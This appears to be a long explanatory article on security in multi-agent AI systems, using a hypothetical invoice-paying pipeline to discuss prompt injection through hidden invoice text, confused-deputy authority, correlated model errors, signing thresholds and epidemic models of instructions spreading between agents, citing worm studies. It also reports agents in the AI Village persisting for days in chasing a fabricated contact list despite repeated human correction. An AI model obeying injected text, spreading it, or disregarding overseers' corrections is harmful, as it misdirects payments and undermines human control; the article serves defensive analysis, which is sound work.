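# Trust boundaries between cooperating AI agents and the security of the whole system

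## Agents, authority and trust boundaries

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool, reads the result and plans again. The tool might be a web search, a database, an email account or a payment service. The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into actions and feeds the results back as more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, treats the loop as the defining feature, so a chatbot that answers once and stops does not count as an agent.

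A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages, or share memory, files or tools, to do a task. The agents may all be copies of one model with different instructions, so the number of models doesn't determine whether a system is multi-agent. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, instead requires that one participant's output be able to affect another. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the work and assigns the parts to sub-agents. Some orchestrators create their sub-agents during the task.

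Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding tools, where an orchestrator hands sub-tasks to parallel workers. But agents that serve different employees already encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person, organisation or credential holder who can authorise an action. Yang and colleagues use the term more broadly and call each agent a principal, as does *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of authority because it distinguishes an agent that holds a key from the company that gave it the key.

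### An invoice system with four agents

A hypothetical company uses four agents to process its supplier invoices. A reader opens invoices from outside the company and summarizes each one. A checker compares the summary with the company's purchase orders and supplier records. An approver signs the invoices that pass, and a payer then calls the payment tool to send the money. All four read and write a shared memory store of notes on suppliers and past invoices. The company is the principal. The payer holds the credential for the payment tool, the approver holds a signing key, the checker can look things up in the company's records, and the reader has access to little besides its inbox and the shared memory.

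The example is plausible. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a similar four-agent pipeline to study forged approvals. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in that agent's workflow can approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

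Suppose a stranger sends an invoice with a line in white text on a white page that says "Bank details changed, finance director has confirmed." The agent reading the invoice copies that into its summary as a fact. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a similar case in which a job applicant hides an order to approve the application in a CV that a model will score.

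The attack works because developers join their own instructions and the outside material into a single text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which strangers could slip commands into a query through a web form. Engineers fixed that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never runs a form entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. Developers can train it to favour some text over other text, or mark the outside material as data, but both measures make attacks harder without ruling them out.

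Once the hidden line determines what the reader outputs, the reader is compromised. An ordinary fault can also compromise a component without an attacker being involved.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees, and where something should check them. Engineers used trust boundaries long before language models existed. Examples in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* include the boundaries between the public internet and a private network, and between two processes on one machine. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication (checking who is making the call) and authorisation (checking whether they are allowed to make it). Data that crosses may need validation before anything relies on it.

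In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, a textbook author reports that some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust", and he now prefers plain "boundaries". Reid and colleagues address the same difficulty by separating trust, one party's stance towards another, from trustworthiness, which would justify that stance. The distinction matters in the invoice system, where the boundary between the reader and the checker is easier to miss than the one between the company's inbox and the outside world. Because the reader belongs to the company, a designer may treat its summary as an internal document, although a stranger supplied most of the words.

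The last boundary is in front of the payment tool. The payer's call to the tool is a request, which becomes a commit when the money moves. A tool gate, which is ordinary program code that checks each request before it takes effect, can therefore stop a wrongful payment even after the approver has been fooled.

### How a compromise travels

Messages are the most obvious route for an attack. The checker receives the reader's summary and cannot reliably tell which sentences came from the invoice and which from the reader's own instructions. Yang and colleagues point out that summarising makes this worse, because each rewrite can drop the origin and purpose of a claim that a later decision depends on. An attacker with access to the channel can also alter messages, replay old ones or forge new ones, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

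Shared memory and files make a compromise last longer. If the reader agent writes "supplier's new bank details confirmed" into the memory store, the note will still be there next month even if somebody deletes the invoice. Reid and colleagues recount a case with no attacker from the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several AI companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that came across the file treated its existence as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Reid and colleagues blame the shared file for the spread. The agents were also chatting, so the file's effect can't be cleanly separated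 from the chat's, but the case shows that a false record can survive days of correction.

When the checker queries a records service, the response, including any instructions someone has planted in it, enters the checker's prompt. Attackers can also exploit a tool's description, because agents pick persuasively described tools more often, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

An attacker with a stolen credential may not need an agent. Anyone who holds the payer's credential can call the payment tool directly, bypassing the three upstream agents. Static keys and keys that several agents share make the theft easier and its effects wider. If the system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can also keep using an old "allow" after the reason for it no longer applies.

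If agents share a model or other software, one attack can affect several of them without passing between them. For example, if the reader, the checker and the approver all run on the same model, one cleverly worded invoice may fool each of them separately. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure measures agreement on ordinary mistakes, not how often one attack fools two models, and some agreement would arise by chance where a question has few wrong answers. It is still a reason to doubt that a second opinion from a similar model is fully independent.

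Real incidents are better documented for some attack routes than for others. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announce a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws. They give a named case each for poisoned memory and the agent supply chain, but none for forged messages between agents or cascading failures. Yang and colleagues describe a chain of several routes in which a compromise spreads between agents, is accepted as evidence in a group decision and gains delegated authority. They assembled this sequence from different papers and don't claim that any one study demonstrated all of it.

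### The confused deputy

The payer's problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics for the programming language to a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned that file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing file, and the records were lost.

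Every part had worked as designed. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy explains that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the licence, and had no way to indicate which of them a given write relied on. One obvious fix, a list of forbidden file names, would need a change every time somebody added a sensitive file. The engineers instead added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two.

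Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there just by knowing the file's name.

In the invoice system, the payer is the deputy. The company has given it authority to move money, but it takes the account number from a document that a stranger wrote. The stranger can't call the payment tool but can still influence where the money goes. In a design that follows Hardy's approach, the approver would issue a permission for one payment of a fixed amount to the account already in the company's records, so nothing in the invoice could redirect it. The approver might still sign for goods that never arrived, because capabilities limit what a request can refer to but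 don't improve the approver's judgement.

Language models make the confused deputy problem harder. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so an agent tends to treat whatever it receives from upstream as sanctioned. David C goes further, arguing that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so a designer can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it does. He hedges this claim, which is a judgement about how current models work and not a proof.

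He also passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is easy to apply to the reader, which should be able to do no more than a stranger could. But the checker, the approver and the payer also handle words that began in the invoice, and if the rule applied to all of them, none could pay a bill. So at some point the system has to stop relying on the stranger's text and use something the company has verified for itself, such as a supplier number and an amount that match a purchase order. Designing trust boundaries is mostly a matter of deciding where that point should be and whether a model or ordinary code does the verifying.

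### What the attacker already holds

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker controls at the start and what needs protecting. The stranger with the doctored invoice can only send mail at the start. In two other threat models, the attacker starts with more control.

In a supply-chain compromise, a model, software package, tool or complete agent arrives corrupted from its supplier. For example, a company might install an invoice-scanning tool whose latest update contains hostile code, or a malicious tool published under a name close to that of a legitimate one. The attacker is assumed to control the component's contents before it reaches the company and, after installation, to have whatever permissions the company grants it. The attacker has no signing key or employee account, and may not even know that this company is a customer. The harm depends heavily on the permissions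 granted. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up, and an attacker who compromises it gets from customer support into the agents that handle billing and refunds.

An insider misuses access that was properly granted. The attacker starts with a valid credential and a recognised role, and often knows the procedures. The insider may be a person, like the employee in an example from the same guidance who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. An agent can also be the insider. If the approver signs false invoices with its own key, every signature is genuine, whatever caused the behaviour, so an identity check will not detect the problem.

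The two models overlap, because a corrupted component has legitimate access from the day the company installs it and looks like an insider to the rest of the system. They are still worth separating because they require different defenses. Vetting suppliers and updates helps against corrupted components, while limiting what a trusted component can do alone helps against insiders. Yang and colleagues instead classify attackers by position, as outsiders, users, members of the system or those who control shared infrastructure. Under that scheme, a corrupted payer is a member, while an attacker who corrupts the software under the shared memory store controls infrastructure and can alter what all four agents read.

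### Three possible answers

Asking whether the whole system is only as secure as its weakest component means little without specifying an attacker and a harm. Here, the attacker is the stranger with the invoice, and the harm is a payment to the stranger's account.

The weakest-component claim is that the system is exactly as secure as its weakest part. Suppose the reader is the agent most easily fooled, and the others accept whatever it passes on. Then the company loses money whenever the reader fails, and making the other three agents harder to fool by direct attack does not prevent these losses.

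The system may be more secure than that if the checker ignores the bank details in the summary and takes them from the company's records. The stranger then gains nothing by fooling the reader alone, because a second component must also fail. A company can protect its approvals in the same way by raising the authority cut, the smallest number of independent signers an attacker must control to authorise an action falsely.

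A system can also be less secure than every one of its parts. The reader accurately summarises the invoice, including the new account number. The checker confirms that the supplier's name and the amount match. The approver signs what the checker has passed, and the payer pays the account in the summary. Each agent does its own task correctly, but the money still goes to the stranger because no agent was assigned to check the account. Yang and colleagues find this pattern in published attacks where outside content reaches a privileged tool through a series of handoffs, each of which looks valid to the agents involved.

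The three cases look the same on the company's bank statement. To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues propose removing the relevant link between agents and running the attack again to see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. They write that the same multi-agent architecture may raise or lower the risk depending on the models, the roles, the protocol and what the system is supposed to protect.

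## What theory says about a system's weakest part

An attacker who needs to compromise only one of four agents, no matter which, has an easier job than one who needs to compromise all four, even if the agents are identical. A system's security therefore depends on how its parts combine and whether they tend to fail together, as well as on how secure each part is.

Made-up figures for the invoice system show how much difference this makes. Suppose an attacker has a 0.10 chance over a year of compromising the reader, and a 0.02 chance of compromising each of the checker, the approver and the payer.

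### When one compromise is enough

If all four agents can call the payment tool and nothing checks their calls, the attacker fails only when every agent holds out. Assume for now that the compromises are independent, so that the fate of one agent carries no information about the others. The attacker's chance of success is then

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.153

where pᵢ is the chance of compromising agent i and ∏ means multiplying over all the agents. The result, 15.3%, is worse than the 10% for the reader alone, so this system is less secure than its weakest part.

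The reader is still the best place to spend money. Making it as secure as the other three agents lowers the total risk to 7.8%, while making the other three perfect lowers it only to 10%. But a system can be weak without containing a weak agent. With fifty agents, each with a 0.02 chance of being compromised, the attacker has a 64% chance of compromising at least one. This figure excludes attacks that spread from one compromised agent to others, which require a different kind of model.

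Without the assumption of independence, the total risk for the four agents could be from 10% to 16%. It is 16% if no attack beats more than one agent, because the agents' individual risks then add up. It is 10% if every attack that beats one of the stronger agents would also beat the reader. The weakest-component claim is exactly right only in the 10% case.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 paper on public goods, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, describes an imaginary round island where each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so its height determines everyone's protection. This rule is exact because a flood has a single height, and water that tops a high dike also tops every lower one. But attacks on agents can't be ranked on a single scale this way. A hidden line in an invoice may fool the agent that reads it without affecting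 the agent that pays it, while a stolen key gives an attacker access to the paying agent without involving the reading agent.

Hirshleifer's opposite case, the best shot, is a ring of missile batteries around a city that all fire at one incoming missile. The city survives if any battery hits, so its safety depends on the best battery. Hirshleifer was mainly interested in what people would choose to contribute. People have less reason to leave the work to others in the weakest-link case than in the best-shot case, because a citizen who neglects a dike gets flooded along with everybody else. The same incentives may matter where several companies each run one agent in a shared workflow, but a company that owns all four agents mostly has to decide where to spend its own budget.

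### When an attack must pass every check

Now suppose that only the payer can reach the payment tool, and that it pays only what the reader, the checker and the approver have all let through. The attacker needs all four to fail on the same invoice. The chance of that is a product, but a product of conditional chances:

P = P(reader fails) × P(checker fails, given that the reader failed) × …

and so on down the line. If the failures were independent, the made-up figures would give 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, which is less than one in a million. It would be a mistake to rely on that number. The 0.02 for the checker might come from a test in which somebody showed the checker doctored invoices. In the pipeline, the checker sees the reader's tidy summary, with the white text gone and the new bank details stated as a fact.

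Suppose the checker accepts such a summary half the time, the approver signs 90% of what the checker passes, and the payer pays 95% of what the approver signs. The chance is now 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 4.3%, which is some 50,000 times the independent figure, although the agents have not changed.

Agents that share a model may have especially high conditional chances. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses mathematically how a model decides whether to adopt another system's answer. Among sources that err equally often, the most damaging is the one whose errors match the wrong answer the receiving model already favours. A checker and a reader built on the same model probably lean towards many of the same wrong answers, so the checker could be worst at catching the reader's mistakes.

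However much the checks depend on one another, an attack that must pass all of them can't succeed more often than it passes the hardest one, provided that check's pass rate is measured on the inputs that actually reach it. If a tool gate compares each account number with the company's own records and lets a wrong one through in one of every thousand attacks, the attacker's chance is at most 0.1%, even if the agents upstream catch nothing. This is close to Hirshleifer's best-shot case, and it favours building one independent check over adding several dependent ones.

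### When two of three approvers must sign

The company could also replace its approver with three approvers and require two signatures for each payment. If the attacker has an independent 0.10 chance of compromising each of them, the chance of getting at least two is

P = 3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028

or 2.8%, which is much better than any approver alone.

Now let the three approvers share a flaw, perhaps because they run on the same model, and let the attacker exploit it with probability 0.05. The flaw compromises all three at once. To keep each approver's total risk at 0.10, the chance of compromising it separately when the flaw plays no part has to be q = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The attacker's chance becomes

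P = 0.05 + 0.95 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³) ≈ 0.058

so the shared flaw roughly doubles the risk, to 5.8%. A tester who examined the approvers one at a time would see no difference, because each still fails 10% of the time.

| What the attacker needs | Independent approvers | Approvers with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

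With independent approvers, requiring a third signature cuts the risk from 2.8% to 0.1%. With the shared flaw, it cuts the risk only from 5.8% to 5.0%, because an attacker who can use the flaw gets all three signatures. In the top row, where any single compromise is enough, the shared flaw lowers the risk because overlapping failures leave the attacker fewer separate ways in. A common model is therefore a disadvantage in designs that rely on a second opinion, but not in every design.

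### How often programs and models fail together

The shared flaw in this example gives any two approvers a correlation of about 0.47, where 0 means they fail independently and 1 means they always fail together. Whether that figure is realistic is an empirical question, and software engineers were asking it about human programmers forty years ago.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. The hoped-for gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Working from the same specification, each student wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.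 Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the students had made the same mistake in geometry, such as overlooking one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Programs from different universities also failed together, so separating the programmers didn't prevent shared failures.

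Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, their response to supporters of N-version programming, describes the experiment as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Butler and Finelli argue more broadly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Language models fail often enough for researchers to measure how much their failures overlap, at least for everyday errors.

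In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models in five coding tools to write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 opening tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual mistake was again geometric. Programs computed the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

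Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Part of the improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the failures. Voting didn't help when two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. A random test would hit one of those inputs about once in 2,400 tries, but an attacker who knows about the mistake can submit one every time.

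The choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of programming language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures had been independent, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%.

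Approvers don't write programs, though. They judge things, and for that the closest evidence comes from studies of models that grade other models' answers. Researchers in this area often convert the average correlation ρ between n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The correlation is uncertain because there were so few errors in 400 pairs, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68. The made-up approvers' correlation of 0.47 is within that interval.

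Using judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the three leading models from different companies, because more independence helps little when the added judges are often wrong.

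Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss in a panel of nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent, and when they all gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli chose to include items that divided the human readers. But a second task, choosing the better of two responses, gave nearly the same figure, 2.0.

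Multiple-choice tests provide broader evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two leaderboards. On one, agreement on wrong answers was 60%, the figure Reid and colleagues cite, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, it was 42% against 13%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of fifteen models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although for 98% of the questions at least one of the fifteen answered correctly.

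All of these figures describe honest mistakes. An attacker can search for a blind spot that the approvers share, which would make them fail together more often than the correlations suggest. But an attack tuned to one model may not work on another. Either way, the measurements are a good reason not to multiply the approvers' failure rates together.

### Counting signers with the authority cut

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, avoid probabilities and count signers instead. For an action x, such as a payment, the company's policy lists the sets of signers whose joint signatures are enough. Call each of these qualified sets Q. The authority cut is the size of the smallest one:

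κ(x) = min |Q|, over all qualified signer sets Q for x

If any one approver can authorise a payment, the cut is one. If a payment needs any two of three approvers, the cut is two, as under the two-person rule that organisations have long used against insiders. Zhu and colleagues apply an old way of describing signing rules to claims that pass between agents, and don't claim to have invented a new kind of cryptography. How models behave under different signing rules is a separate question that requires experiments.

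Because the definition takes a minimum, a weakest-link rule applies to the routes to authorisation rather than to the agents. If the company requires two of its three approvers to sign but lets the finance director approve urgent payments alone, the cut is one. Adding approvers to the ordinary route won't raise it.

The cut also leaves out how many targets the attacker can choose from. A rule that accepts any two of twenty managers and a rule that accepts any two of three approvers both have a cut of two. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each one, the chance of compromising at least two is 2.8% with the three approvers and 61% with the twenty managers.

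The cut is a true lower limit on what the attacker needs only if different parties control the credentials and nobody shares or forges them. The limit fails if the company keeps two approvers' keys in the same store, since one theft then yields both. It also fails if an attacker can replay an old signature, so the verifier has to check that each signature is recent and belongs to this particular payment.

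Signers that the attacker doesn't control must also refuse to sign false claims they have no support for. A hurried human approver can break this assumption, as can an agent that believes a doctored summary. If a fooled agent counts as compromised, a cut of two still means that the attacker needs two compromised signers. But two approvers running on the same model may both be fooled by the same invoice, so a cut of two may take the attacker no more effort than a cut of one.

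The verifier must also be trustworthy, and every route to the payment must pass through it. An attacker who can change the tool gate's code, or who finds another way to instruct the bank, doesn't need any signatures.

Zhu and colleagues also assume, pessimistically, that a compromised signer can sign any correctly formed false claim and that the verifier has no independent way to look up the truth. The company can do better on the second point if its tool gate looks up the account number in the supplier records and those records are sound.

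### A trust score that becomes the minimum

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, turn the weakest-link idea into a formula for deciding what an agent may do. They give each agent five trust values between 0 and 1, which they call layers. These cover whether the agent's information is reliable, whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it keeps to its role, and its social and institutional standing. The values rise when the agent passes checks and fall faster when it fails them. The system then combines them in a generalised mean:

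Φ_p = (∑ αᵢTᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here Tᵢ is the trust in layer i, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and p is an exponent the designer chooses. If the score drops below a threshold, the agent loses the permission in question.

If four layers score 0.9 and one scores 0.3, with equal weights, the formula gives 0.78 when p is 1, which is the ordinary average. It gives 0.64 at p = −1 and 0.39 at p = −6, the value of p that Nipu and colleagues use in their simulation. As p goes to minus infinity, the score approaches 0.3, the minimum.

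A second setting, from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (full dependence), controls how much the formula lowers each layer's trust value for weakness in the layers it depends on, before averaging. With p at minus infinity, no dependence gives the weakest layer's value, 0.3, and full dependence gives the product of all five values, about 0.2. If each trust value were the chance that a layer holds, that product would be the chance that nothing fails, which is the calculation for a system where one compromise is enough to defeat the whole. The designer's settings therefore determine whether the agent is rated as trustworthy as its weakest layer or less trustworthy than that, so the result isn't evidence of which is true.

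No setting lets the score represent a second check that catches the first one's failures, because a mean always lies between its smallest and largest values and the dependence setting can only lower those values. Three approvers who each hold out 90% of the time would score at most 0.90 for any p. Yet a rule that requires two of three signatures withstands the attacker 97.2% of the time if the approvers are independent. Nipu and colleagues' score rates the layers of one agent and isn't meant to estimate the security of a whole system. A cautious rule may well be right for deciding who gets dangerous permissions. But the score assumes weakest-link behaviour, so it isn't evidence that real systems behave that way.

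Their test doesn't change this. It simulates a single agent with assumed reliabilities and runs no language model. At step 80 the reliability of the agent's information drops from about 0.9 to 0.3 while its cooperative behaviour stays at 0.93, and the formula withdraws the permission an average of 3.1 steps later. A controller that used only cooperative behaviour would never have withdrawn it, which is a fair argument for monitoring more than one signal. But the result depends on checks that detect the drop. An attacker's agent that kept passing those checks and lied only about one supplier's bank account would not change the score.

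## Models and simulations of spread through many agents

Once an attacker has compromised one agent, the damage depends partly on how many others that agent can compromise. Researchers have borrowed a model from epidemiology to estimate this number.

### Contacts, transmission and recovery

In the simplest version, an agent is either susceptible (working normally) or infected (compromised and able to pass the compromise on). In each cycle, or round of interaction, an infected agent contacts k other agents and infects each susceptible one with probability q. It also recovers with probability γ per cycle, perhaps because somebody resets it. A recovered agent can be infected again, so epidemiologists call this an SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible.

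While nearly all the agents are susceptible, an infected agent causes kq new infections per cycle, and it stays infected for 1/γ cycles on average. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number:

R₀ = kq / γ

An outbreak can grow if R₀ is above 1, because each infected agent more than replaces itself, and it dies out if R₀ is below 1. Growth slows as more contacts fall on agents that are already infected, and the outbreak levels off when a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the agents is infected.

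Suppose a company runs several hundred invoice agents, and a compromised one contacts two others per cycle, infects a tenth of its contacts and goes unnoticed for ten cycles. R₀ is 2, and about half the agents end up infected. If the company finds compromised agents in four cycles instead, R₀ is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out, although every agent is as easy to fool as before.

### From simulated chat to working software

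Two simulations from 2024 introduced the idea of an infection among language-model agents. One of them, *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text, and let them chat in random pairs. One doctored image in one agent's memory was enough to infect almost all of them, with no further action by the attacker. If each agent has one partner per round, the number infected can at most double each round, so infecting a million agents takes at least twenty rounds. The paper also derives a condition under which a defence provably restrains the spread, but leaves open how to build a practical defence that meets it.

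*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes a similar experiment with text, using 10 to 50 copies of GPT-4o in a simulated town. The infection reached every agent in 4.7 turns when there were ten agents and in about 11 turns when there were fifty. This happened only when the attack also inflated the score that decided which memories an agent recalled. Otherwise, ordinary memories displaced the instruction and the infection was gone after three turns. In SIS terms, the agents recovered too quickly for the infection to persist.

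Both designs paired agents at random, so neither could show how often real agents would meet. Later work has confirmed that an infection can make several hops in software that people use. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, produced chains of three infected agents within each of three open-source agent frameworks, and one chain that crossed between frameworks, all without human action after the first message. They withhold the frameworks' names while the maintainers work on fixes, and they report most results as ticks in a table without the number of trials. Their results show that infections can spread between frameworks but don't provide a rate to use in the model.

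### A projection for 40,000 assistants

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how often attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging apps. In an isolated testbed, they counted an attack as successful if the attacker's instruction stayed in the victim's configuration, took effect after a restart and appeared in the victim's later messages. Over 2,250 trials, the success rate ranged from 40% for agents running Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those running MiniMax-M2.5.

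They then projected what would happen among 40,000 assistants if each infected one contacted five others per cycle. That gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 new infections per cycle for the more resistant model and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for the less resistant one. Zhang and colleagues label these figures R₀ on their graphs, but they cover only one cycle. With the assumed recovery rate of 5%, an infected assistant lasts twenty cycles on average, so the simple formula gives reproduction numbers of 40 and 84. Zhang and colleagues convert the per-cycle figures into continuous rates before comparing them with the threshold:

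R₀ = ln(1 + kq) / −ln(1 − γ)

This gives 21 and 32, both far above 1. The table applies the same formula to other inputs. In the table, 63% is the average success rate across all five models tested.

| Contacts per cycle | Success per contact | Recovery per cycle | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 5% | 97% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 37% |
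| 1 | 63% | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 0% |

With one contact and 5% recovery, an infected assistant causes only 0.63 new infections per cycle, but 90% of the assistants end up infected because each infected one has many cycles to infect others. The 2.0 and 4.2 therefore should not be compared with the threshold of 1.

Zhang and colleagues measured the success rates. They also tested whether agents removed the instruction on their own, and in all 90 trials it was still there after five restarts. The population of 40,000 comes from the OpenClaw project's count of active installations. But the five contacts, the 5% recovery rate, the even mixing and the use of one model by the entire population are all assumptions. The 5% represents occasional manual oversight. A cycle has no length in hours or days, so the projection can't be used to estimate how long anyone would have to react.

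Whether an outbreak dies out depends mostly on the assumed recovery rate. With five contacts and 5% recovery, the attack's success rate would have to fall to about 1% before the outbreak died out, so it hardly matters that one model is twice as easy to infect as another. With 50% recovery, the success rate would have to fall below 20%. None of the five models is that resistant on average across the nine variants of the attack, but success rates vary widely between variants, from 16% to 74% for Kimi-K2.5. An outbreak of the weakest variants would die out with 50% recovery, though an attacker would presumably choose a stronger one.

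A single "contact" in these trials can also be a long exchange, with up to three attempts of up to eight turns each. The first attempt succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 only 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues expect real infections to spread more slowly than in their testbed, because real channels are busier and a human may notice an odd request to change a configuration.

### Outbreaks through shared documents

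*AgentWorm* assumes a contact rate, whereas in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) contacts arise from simulated office work and social life. Each person has an assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants never message each other. They read and write documents when their users ask, and the users share the documents. The largest simulations had 30 assistants, ran for up to 60 time steps and began with three infected documents. Each of four models was run once in each of three such communities, so there were only three runs per model.

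The attack reached 60–80% of the assistants when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps infected an average of 1.3 others when running on Luna and 2.1 on Kimi-K2.6, with the other two models in between. These averages count every infection an assistant caused before the run ended, so the comparable figures from Zhang and colleagues are 21 and 32.

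Limited contact explains part of the gap. In smaller simulations with the same models, an assistant that read an infected document adopted its contents 69–100% of the time, but only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. In the large runs, the number of infected assistants rose almost linearly, by about one every two steps, whereas it rose exponentially in the 2024 simulations.

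The reproduction numbers are rough because they are based on 19 to 30 early infections per model. A single Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and excluding it lowers that model's number from 2.1 to about 1.4. The small population also lowers the numbers, because an assistant that would have infected ten others can't when most of the thirty assistants are already infected. The same attack might have a higher reproduction number in a larger organisation with as much document sharing.

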